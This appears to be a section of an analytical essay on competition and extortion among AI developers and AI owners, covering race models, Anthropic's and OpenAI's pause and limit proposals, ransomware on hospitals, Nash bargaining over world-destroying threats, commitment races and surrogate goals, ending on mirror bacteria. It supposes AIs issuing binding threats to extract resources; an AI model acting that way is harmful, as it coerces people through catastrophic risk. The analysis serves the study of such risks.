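| Who values the other's win at 2 | Who moves first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A | A surrenders and B wins |
| A only | B | B presses: B wins 60% of the time, ruin 40% |
| Both | Either | Both pass and each wins 50% of the time |
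| Neither | Either | The first mover presses: it wins 60% of the time, ruin 40% |

An owner that cares is at no disadvantage against a rival that cares too, though either would win more often if it alone stopped caring. A's handicap also depends on the chance of winning by pressing the button. A is handicapped only when that chance is between 50% and two thirds, because B would not press below that range and A would press above it.

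Christiano thought recklessness was probably not a big problem. One reason follows from his general argument about long-run values, since anyone who wants to influence the distant future has to survive to do so. A growth maximizer loses everything if the world is ruined, so it should also want to avoid ruin.

But B also prefers winning to ruin. It presses ahead because losing to A would be just as bad as ruin. An owner's recklessness depends on how bad it considers losing compared with ruin, and a growth maximizer that expected a rival to take everything would have little reason to be careful.

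B would pass if A's win were worth more than 0.6 to B, a fifth of what B's own win is worth, and then A would pass too. A could try to arrange this by promising B a share of the prize. Christiano's view is therefore most convincing where the loser keeps something and can trust the winner's promise.

### Skill, caution and information in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

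Unlike a single careful developer, the teams also have an enmity, e, toward their rivals. A team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In Dai's game, B has an enmity of 1 and A has an enmity of one third.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each of these extra wins is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes those wins riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

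Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as skipping precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
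| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and in most situations, having more teams does too. Teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

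The 2013 model gives every team the same enmity, so it doesn't compare a careful team with a reckless one, but its equations can also be solved for two teams with different enmities. If µ = 1, neither team knows any capabilities, and both have an enmity of 1, then both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each team succeeds safely 25% of the time, and disaster happens the other 50% of the time.

If one team instead doesn't care who succeeds, it takes every precaution. Its hostile rival then becomes more careful too, choosing a safety level of about 0.82. The careful team finishes first only a third of the time, but always safely, so its chance of succeeding safely rises from 25% to 33%. The rival's chance rises to 54%, and the risk of disaster falls to 12%.

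The careful team has fallen well behind its rival, yet it succeeds more often than it would have by copying the rival. An owner who wanted a good future would therefore choose to be careful, even though this is a failure of strategy-stealing if judged only by relative influence.

### Developers that can slow down and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Both firms care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced of the firms' AIs gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

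If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and the leader waits when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to.

For example, suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Racing would leave both better off only if its risk of disaster were equivalent to a loss of less than about 10% a year. If the risk were higher, even two growth maximizers would do better by keeping pace with safety research, which supports Christiano's view. They still might not do so, because each also has to trust the other to hold back.

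Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. Openness makes firms less tempted to break an agreement to go slowly, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information helps when teams can use it to respond to one another, but it is dangerous when they can only use it to decide how much risk to take.

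*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem when monitoring is poor. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If neither can see clearly what the other is doing, they fall into a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

The risk of disaster needed to make self-interested developers act safely depends heavily on how much a careful developer loses to a reckless rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two developers that always act safely earn 59 points each. A safe developer earns only 5.4 against an unsafe one, which earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. When developers must choose one policy and keep to it, mutual safety is stable only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5%. Mutual recklessness remains stable until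 the chance reaches 92.1%, so self-interest can keep both developers reckless even when disaster is very likely.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has tried to be more careful than its rivals while competing with them to build the most capable AI. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build more powerful AI outran its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

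The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a model came close to the next level before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

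The 2023 text said little about what rivals might do. A footnote warned against a "race to the bottom" and said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The policy allowed for one emergency. If someone such as a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

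Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the unilateral promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

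An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

- If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match their overall precautions, and delay until it can.

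Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, where restraint would set Anthropic back the most. Version 3.1, issued in April, made it clearer that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, so pausing in such a race would be at the company's discretion.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new policy that had less to do with rivals. Its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before the trials ended. The government had become less interested in regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would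 have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic says its original policy had some success. It introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, so the precautions they copied no longer put Anthropic at a disadvantage to them.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some had concluded that safety commitments from AI developers were worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Semafor quoted an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

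The theory of races gives this explanation some support. A developer that offers to slow down only if its rivals do may give them an extra reason to slow down, which an unconditional pause would not. But rivals must be able to see that the offer is genuine, and Anthropic must be able to see what they are doing. The appendix says the company will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

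Anthropic also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Like Norway's parliament, it changed the rule before suffering the full losses from keeping it, so its experience doesn't show how much a developer would lose from a long pause.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic held to other limits in a dispute that did become expensive. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026, the Pentagon asked two major defense contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, and it later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

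The courts disagreed about whether the government could do this. A federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

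The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This could be a problem for any developer that wants a say in how customers use its AI, because the control that lets it enforce an ethical limit may also make a military customer see the product as unreliable.

The designation favors rivals that will sell to the military on the government's terms. They can compete for the work Anthropic loses, and perhaps for business from contractors that would rather avoid a supplier the Pentagon distrusts. Anthropic could copy them by dropping its conditions, so it is held back by its values rather than a lack of skill. An agreement among developers would be difficult, because a rival that doesn't object to these uses gains from Anthropic's refusal. By contrast, a rival that fears an AI disaster has something to gain from an agreement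 to slow down.

A developer that limits how a powerful customer can use its AI can also lose more than that sale. When Norway's fund declines to buy a company's shares, other investors can buy them, and usually nothing more happens. But the US government responded to Anthropic's conditions with a measure that could affect Anthropic's business with other customers.

### Growing while keeping some limits

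Anthropic nevertheless kept growing, and it went public in November 2026, while the appeals court's ruling was in force. The investors who bought shares evidently didn't expect the dispute to destroy the company, either because military work was a small part of its business or because they thought the designation wouldn't last. So a developer can refuse some customers, spend money on safeguards and still keep growing.

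Nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown without its limits. Some customers may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, and some researchers may prefer to work for one. If so, the limits made up for some of the growth they prevented. Anthropic also had successful products, and their effect on its value can't be separated from the effect of its limits. A company that had made the same promises and failed would attract much less attention.

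More importantly, Anthropic is itself racing. It kept training more capable models throughout this period, and it withdrew the promise that could have forced it to stop while rivals continued. Its growth shows that a developer can grow under limits that still let it race, but provides little evidence about whether one could withstand staying behind for years.

A careful developer that succeeds may also speed up its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI developers that compete for a commercial prize, and finds that each extra competitor makes every developer less willing to accept delay. Joining the race to influence it might still be worthwhile, but the founders of a careful company have to count this effect as a drawback.

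### What a common rule could achieve

If one developer would lose a lot by restraining itself, several could try to slow down together. Gan estimates the possible benefit for three developers as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This transition takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests.

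Developers race in this model because each wants to arrive first and counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would hurt all of them. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 4.1%. These numbers are not a forecast, because the 18 months and the 75% both come from a worked example by another group, the AI Futures Project.

The rule would have to be extremely strict. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so reducing the share used for research delays progress only a little. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to just 22. According to the model's equation, extending it to 69 months would require a share of about 0.06%. The computers could still serve customers and do safety research, but almost all research on making AI more capable would stop.

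If one developer adopts the same limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly and much of the danger remains. Unilateral restraint did better in the comparison of a careful and a hostile team, because only the winner of that race can cause a disaster, whereas in Gan's model any developer's AI can.

Support for joint restraint grew quickly in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

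The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race, although the audits could make each developer's work safer.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

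Pachocki proposed an actual limit on November 22. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to exceed a certain level of capability until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI, for example by inventing a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

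The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

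Developers would need a common scale to share a limit, and they don't have one. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides the same text into more of them. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 990. If the first divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. The second would seem far closer to the limit.

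Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But the loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If developers capped only the earlier stage of training, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

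Publishing the figures was a small act of restraint. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic replied in kind, which is encouraging because developers that exchange information can more easily respond to each other's restraint.

In an essay on November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also reported a larger sacrifice, writing that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." The Rupture Brief noted that neither their essay nor Pachocki's provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Without such checks, a developer that kept to the limit would have to trust rivals to measure themselves honestly.

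An agreement among American companies would also leave out developers elsewhere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explains why even self-interested countries might accept a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a race that ends safely keeps whatever the winner's advantage doesn't take away. The smaller that advantage, the less reason either country has to risk disaster for it, just as a consolation prize would stop B from pressing the button.

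American competition law may also stand in the way. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). In the subscribers' account, joint restraint works much like the price-fixing in the vending machine tests, by letting sellers give customers less than competition would.

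Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let developers discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

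## Ransom demands on hospitals and threats to destroy what others value

An extortionist threatens to cause a disaster unless someone pays, and can profit even if the disaster never happens, whereas a reckless developer accepts some risk of disaster in order to win. Extortion works best against people who care about something fragile, and criminals regularly use it against hospitals. Ransomware gangs lock an organization's computers, steal its files, or both, then demand money to restore the systems or keep the files private.

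### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacists and insurers. It handles 15 billion medical claims a year, nearly 40% of the total, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. On February 21, 2024, a criminal group known as BlackCat or ALPHV locked its systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that pharmacists had to submit claims by hand and that a rural medical practice struggled to pay its staff (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals in March, and 94% reported a financial impact and 74% reported effects on direct patient care.

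Witty decided to pay. He told senators that the company had sent $22 million in Bitcoin to try to protect patients' data (RISE Health, *UnitedHealth CEO says the company paid $22M ransom to protect patient data*). But a criminal who claimed to have given BlackCat access to Change's network said the gang had kept the whole ransom. This person also claimed to still have the data, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2024).

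BlackCat then shut down. A month later, a different group, RansomHub, demanded a second ransom for the same files. SecurityWeek's *Second Ransomware Group Extorting Change Healthcare* (2024) suggests that the accomplice had joined RansomHub, and that the first large, quick payment made another seem likely.

The attack affected about 192.7 million people, according to the final count in PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. Besides paying the ransom, UnitedHealth had to rebuild Change's technology from scratch, and by late April it had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals in early payments and interest-free loans. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024) put the lost profit that year at up to $1.6 billion, more than 70 times the ransom.

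### How often victims pay

Victims have become much less willing to pay. The blockchain research company Chainalysis estimates that 78.9% paid in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Coveware, a company that advises victims, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of the incidents it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The average payment was $1,025,278 and the median was $400,000.

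Another security company, GuidePoint, handled 29 negotiations in the same quarter. Just under 21% of the clients paid, compared with 50% a year earlier, but the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, notes that only about six clients paid, so the average means little.

Health care has followed the same trend. *Healthcare Ransom Payments Keep Falling. Downtime Still Drives The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the Ponemon Institute surveyed 705 IT staff at health care organizations and found that 31% of those hit by ransomware paid in 2026, down from 51% in 2022. These figures don't show hospitals paying far more often than other victims, even though lives are at stake.

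Surveys disagree about how many victims pay. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) cites the security company Proofpoint's finding that 54% of victims worldwide pay. In Britain 58% do, and 22% of those who pay face another demand. Coveware and GuidePoint count only their own clients, who may get better advice than most victims, so the true payment rate is uncertain.

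Refusals have not stopped the attacks. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while total payments stayed almost the same, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million once it has traced all the payments. Gangs therefore earned about a third less per claimed attack. In the third quarter of 2026, they listed a record 2,830 victims on their data-leak sites, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. Gangs mostly list victims who haven't paid, so more refusals may account for part of the rise.

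Attacks can remain profitable, and so continue, even when most victims refuse to pay. Suppose an attack costs a gang $50,000 and each victim who pays gives it $400,000. If 80% pay, the gang makes an average profit of $270,000 per attack. If 20% pay, it still makes $30,000. Attacks lose money only when fewer than one victim in eight pays.

### Harm to patients

In the Ponemon survey, an average of 74% of affected organizations across four types of attack said the attacks had disrupted patient care. Among organizations whose patients suffered because of an attack on a supplier, 35% said death rates rose. These are the impressions of IT staff, only 40% of whom worked for organizations that treat patients.

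In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay used hospital records to estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the American public insurance program mainly for older people. The full number would be higher, since the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance.

### How a 1% minority could demand half

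Christiano gives an example of extortion on a much larger scale, in which a minority with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless the majority agrees to an even split.

The mathematician John Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how such a demand could succeed. His solution starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Under a few conditions, including that sides in identical positions should gain equally, the two sides will choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over that point.

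Let the world's resources add up to 1, and suppose that each side values resources in proportion to their amount. If the majority would get a and the minority b without an agreement, and the majority's share under an agreement is x, the product is

(x − a)(1 − x − b).

The two factors always add up to 1 − a − b, so their product is largest when they are equal. This gives x = (1 + a − b)/2.

Without threats, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so x is 0.99 and the majority has no reason to concede anything. If the minority can reduce both sides to zero, a and b are both 0 and x falls to 0.5.

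| What happens if bargaining fails | Disagreement point (majority, minority) | Agreed split |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps what it has | (0.99, 0.01) | 99% and 1% |
| The minority destroys everything | (0, 0) | 50% and 50% |
| The majority destroys the minority's resources | (0.99, 0) | 99.5% and 0.5% |
| The majority destroys everything | (0, 0) | 50% and 50% |

The last two rows show why the majority can't make an equally effective threat. The minority has so little to lose that threatening its resources gains the majority only half a percentage point. If the majority threatens to destroy everything, it creates the disagreement point the minority wanted.

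The majority may do even worse if extra resources matter less to it the more it has. Many people would be nearly as happy with one galaxy as with a thousand. Suppose the majority's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the resources is half as good as all of them. Nash's solution then gives it only a third, because holding out for more would risk losing everything for a gain it values less.

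Several threateners would also do more damage than one. If ten separate minorities could each destroy the world, the simplest version of the solution, with linear values, would divide the resources equally among all eleven parties, leaving the majority with about 9%.

The same problem can arise between two owners who each hold half of all resources. Suppose one is a growth maximizer that can, without losing anything itself, harm people whose safety matters as much to the other, human-centered owner as a fifth of all resources. The two would split the benefit of avoiding this harm equally, so the human-centered owner would hand over a tenth of all resources and keep 40%. The human-centered owner can't make the same threat if its rival cares about nobody. It could threaten to destroy property that matters just as much to the rival, but only if it were able and willing to do so.

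### Whether the threat is believable

The weak step in Christiano's example is the assumption that the majority would believe the threat. If the majority refuses, the minority can keep its 0.01 or destroy the world and have nothing. A minority that cared only about its resources would keep them, and a majority that knew this would refuse.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an introduction to the theory of threats, gives a smaller example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob were certain that she would carry out the threat, he would pay as much as $4,750 under Nash's solution. But once Bob has refused, Alice would lose $500 and gain nothing by pressing the button.

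An extortionist can succeed without being certain to carry out the threat. If the minority demands half of everything, a majority that maximizes its expected share should give in only if it thinks the chance of destruction is above about 49%. If the minority demands 5% of everything, a chance just above 4% is enough. Extortionists therefore have a reason to demand much less than the damage they could cause, as ransomware gangs usually do.

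The minority may also find a way to make its threat binding, for example by building a machine that will automatically destroy the world if the majority refuses. Having little to lose makes the minority more dangerous. It risks only 0.01 to win 0.5, so even a binding threat is worth making if it has more than a 2% chance of success.

Ransomware gangs have less trouble making their threats credible, because they lose almost nothing by publishing stolen files, and doing so frightens the next victim. Their promises are harder to believe. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of victims threatened solely over stolen data paid. Victims who pay to unlock their computers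 can at least check whether the computers work again.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

Nuclear-armed states can threaten enormous destruction, usually at great risk to themselves. If such threats worked easily, these states should be able to extract concessions from everyone else.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) found otherwise in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, which examined about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behavior or give something up. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time and other states about a third. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for making demands. The weapons add little to a state's ability to seize what it wants, and using them over a limited dispute would harm the attacker so much that its opponents doubt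 the threat.

In the same issue of the journal, Matthew Kroenig took a more favorable view of what nuclear weapons can achieve in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its basic goals. Those goals could include defending something the state already had, so the finding doesn't show that nuclear states can easily take things from others.

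Any list of threats also omits any weak state that gives in before anyone threatens it. The recorded threats may therefore be mostly the difficult cases, and nuclear weapons might have more influence than Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates suggest.

The historical record still counts against the even split, since no nuclear power has won anything close to half of another's wealth by threatening to destroy it. But a nuclear state has cities and people to lose, while Christiano's minority has only 1% of the world's resources. An AI might also be able to commit to a threat in a way no president can. The record is therefore most reassuring about threateners that have a lot to lose and can change their minds.

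### Refusing to pay

Potential victims can deter threats by being known to refuse demands, because a threat that won't be rewarded isn't worth making. But it is hard to keep refusing when doing so could cause serious harm. A hospital whose patients are in danger may prefer to pay, even if a universal refusal to pay would make every hospital safer.

A legal ban on ransom payments takes away a hospital's choice of whether to pay. On December 3, 2026, the British government announced such a ban in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It would cover hospitals, schools, councils and critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill and to publish further details in an action plan later in December.

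Other organizations could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours, but the government has left out an earlier proposal to let officials block some payments beforehand, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. The government also won't publish a list of the infrastructure operators covered by the ban, and a gang that doesn't know a company is forbidden to pay has no reason to leave it alone. This is less of a problem for hospitals and schools, which are easy to recognize, but experts also doubt that gangs choose their victims carefully enough for a partial ban to deter them.

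Ministers also have to uphold the ban when patients start dying. Gangs that expect an exception may attack a hospital to find out whether they will get one. Backups make it easier to keep refusing because a victim that has them loses less by not paying. Hinton quotes a software executive's account of hospitals that refused to pay and restored their systems in about three weeks, though that is a long time for a hospital to work without them.

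### When both sides commit first

Committing to refuse can be dangerous if the other side is also committing. Suppose the majority makes itself unable to give in, while the minority builds its automatic machine. If the majority acts first and the minority knows it, the minority has no reason to build the machine. If the minority acts first, the majority has a strong reason to concede. If both act before learning what the other has done, the majority can't concede and the machine destroys the world.

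Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) called this situation a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. Each side wants to commit early, before it has had time to think carefully. It may also avoid learning about its opponent's commitments so that those commitments can't influence it. Very capable AIs would not necessarily escape the problem, because thinking longer means committing later.

Human-centered owners are at a particular disadvantage in a race to commit first if they want to reflect before making irreversible decisions. A growth maximizer with a simple goal may need less reflection. But it also loses everything if the two sides' commitments conflict, so it has a reason to agree on safer ways to bargain.

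### Giving threateners a harmless target

Tobias Baumann, a researcher who studies how to prevent extreme suffering, proposed one such method in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An AI's makers would give it an extra, deliberately pointless goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size. The AI would respond to a threat to make the sphere exactly as it would to a threat against people. If making the sphere is slightly easier than hurting people, an extortionist should threaten to make the sphere. If the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody suffers.

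The surrogate goal works only if extortionists believe that the AI really has it, which may require them to inspect the AI. The AI also must not become more willing to give in, or it will attract more threats. The method fails against anyone who wants to cause the original harm for its own sake. Hospitals can't use this method today, because no gang would believe that hospital managers cared as much about a sphere as about their patients.

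Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) developed a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. They call it safe if this holds whatever the parties' representatives would have done, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go.

For example, two owners might let their AIs bargain over some territory. Each AI can insist on having it or yield, and if both insist, they go to war. The owners don't know how often this will happen, but they could tell both AIs to bargain exactly as before and leave the territory empty for a few years instead of going to war. If a few empty years are better for both owners than a war, neither can lose from the change. The AIs must still treat the empty years as if they were as bad as war, or they would insist more often.

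These methods reduce the destruction that threats cause, but they don't restore the victim's share. If the majority's AI would have handed over half of the world to prevent its destruction, it would hand over the same half to prevent the sphere. The reduced destruction could still be a large gain for a human-centered owner that cares a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes.

### Disarming the threatener

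A large majority can also stop a minority from acquiring the means to carry out its threat, which would protect the majority's share as well as the world. In the linear example, the majority loses 49% of all resources in an even split, so it would be better off with effective prevention that used less than that. If effective policing took 5%, the majority would keep 94%.

Police action against ransomware shows why this is difficult. LockBit has listed fewer victims each quarter of 2026 and has dropped out of the ten most active gangs, but some of its partners seem to have moved to rivals. Pogorelec reports that 117 groups claimed victims in the third quarter, 42 of them for the first time. Most of the gangs that attack Britain are based in Russia, where British police can't arrest them, so the government has relied partly on sanctions against 63 Russian-speaking criminals.

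A majority trying to prevent the destruction of the world would need much better results, because missing a single threatener could be enough. If a weapon required rare materials and large factories, the majority could look for those, but a weapon that needs only a small laboratory, as some biological weapons might, would require much more intrusive surveillance. A human-centered owner that isn't part of a majority would have to persuade others to do the policing, and would then depend on them not to use the same powers against it.

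## Mirror bacteria and the cost of keeping humans alive

Some hazards would harm people, animals and crops but leave machines untouched. An owner who cares about people has to guard against them, while an owner who wants only growth may be able to ignore them. Mirror bacteria, which don't exist, are an extreme example. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued against creating them.

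### A danger to living things but not to machines

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids to build proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Two of the 38 scientists, writing in Think Global Health, compared the problem mirror bacteria pose to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. The original warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains that a body might not notice mirror bacteria, might respond to them weakly and might not reliably make antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not be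 able to eat them.

The scientists called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but they could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most had started out skeptical. The immunologist Timothy Hand wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he realized that the problem would start earlier, when the body has to detect the bacteria, as Ornes (2026) reported in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

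Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-authored the warning, sounded more certain in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), where he predicted that mirror bacteria would "completely or almost completely escape immune surveillance".

Others think the danger is exaggerated. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin says short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, because the drugs don't depend on handedness. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants more research.

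Both sides reason from the behavior of separate molecules, and nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. Perrin's point about antibiotics is also more reassuring for people than for the plants and animals they depend on. A hospital can give a patient an antibiotic, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could use countermeasures across the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop the spread.

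### Restraint that cost little

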